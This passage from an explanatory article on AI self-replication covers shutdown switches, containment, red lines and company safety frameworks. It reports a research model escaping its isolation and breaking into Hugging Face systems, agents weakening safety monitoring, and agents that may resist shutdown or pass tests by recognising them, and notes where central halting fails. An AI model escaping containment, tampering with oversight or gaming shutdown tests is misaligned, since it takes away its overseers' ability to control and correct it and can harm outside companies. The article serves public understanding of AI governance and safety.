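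OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that same month, describes the switch as one of several layers of protection. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think training a model to behave well is reliable enough by itself. It adopted stricter measures after a research model got past its isolation in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now trains frontier models without internet access and has its strongest models continually look for weaknesses in the containment.

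Central halting can stop an agent as long as the model's weights stay on OpenAI's servers, even if the agent is breaking into other companies' systems, because it needs new output from the model for every step. Central halting can't stop a copy running on someone else's machine. This limitation applies to every open-weight model from the day of its release, and would apply to a closed model if someone stole the weights.

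An agent may also tamper with its shutdown switch. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Rana and Singh would require developers to specify shutdown tests in advance and run them under conditions unlike those in training. Such tests can detect an agent that resists shutdown, but a resistant agent may still pass if it recognizes the test.

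### Rules and company commitments

Public statements on AI have mentioned self-replication for almost a decade, but few include anything as specific as a reaction time or a cap on copies. Pan and colleagues cite the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 as an early warning about systems that can copy and improve themselves. Thousands of researchers and business leaders, including Stephen Hawking, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, endorsed the principles. Since then, many international statements have listed self-replication among a few red lines. In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing and set red lines, one of which was AI systems copying themselves without human approval.

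It isn't obvious when a system has crossed a red line on self-replication. The systems that copied themselves at Fudan would break a rule against having the ability, but mostly not a rule against copying without approval, because the researchers had asked them to copy themselves. Statements that set these red lines are not binding, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's red line for self-replication is a research institute's standard, not Chinese law.

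The European Union has binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can follow its code of practice to show that they comply. The code treats replication as part of the wider risk of losing control of a model. Rana and Singh criticize current frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, for concentrating on matters such as intended use, capability and human oversight. They consider these necessary, but think the frameworks do not identify when an AI system becomes a population of agents that persist, change and undergo selection.

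Pan and colleagues reported in March 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all put self-replication without human help at the highest level of risk in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework listed "self-replication with minimal human instruction" as a critical risk. In April 2025, OpenAI revised the framework and moved autonomous replication to a list of subjects for further research, without a threshold of its own.

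A reasonable argument for this change is that an agent that can replicate is dangerous mainly if it also escapes control, which a company can test for more directly. But a replication threshold would have required companies to explain what they were doing about the steep rise in success rates that Palisade reported in May 2026.

A framework's scope matters as much as its categories. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which the company wrote to meet EU and Californian law, covers its released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that result from getting around oversight. The model that broke out of OpenAI's research systems in July was an internal model that the company did not plan to release, so the limited coverage of internal models may be the most important part of the framework for self-replication.

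### A precedent from nanotechnology

People have previously written rules for replicators that did not yet exist. In 1999, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with future technologies, drafted guidelines for nanotechnology in response to fears that molecule-sized machines might copy themselves without limit. The central idea was to prevent such machines from replicating outside an artificial environment, for instance by making them depend on a substance not found in nature. The guidelines also discouraged designs that could evolve.

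Tierra's simulated computer was a safeguard of this kind. An agent that can't work without a company's servers is similarly dependent, though less so if it can switch to an open-weight model. The guidelines remain untested because nobody has built the machines they were meant to control. Replication is also harder to control in software, because almost any computer on the internet can store, run and send a program, whereas a field or river would contain few of the special ingredients a molecular machine needs.
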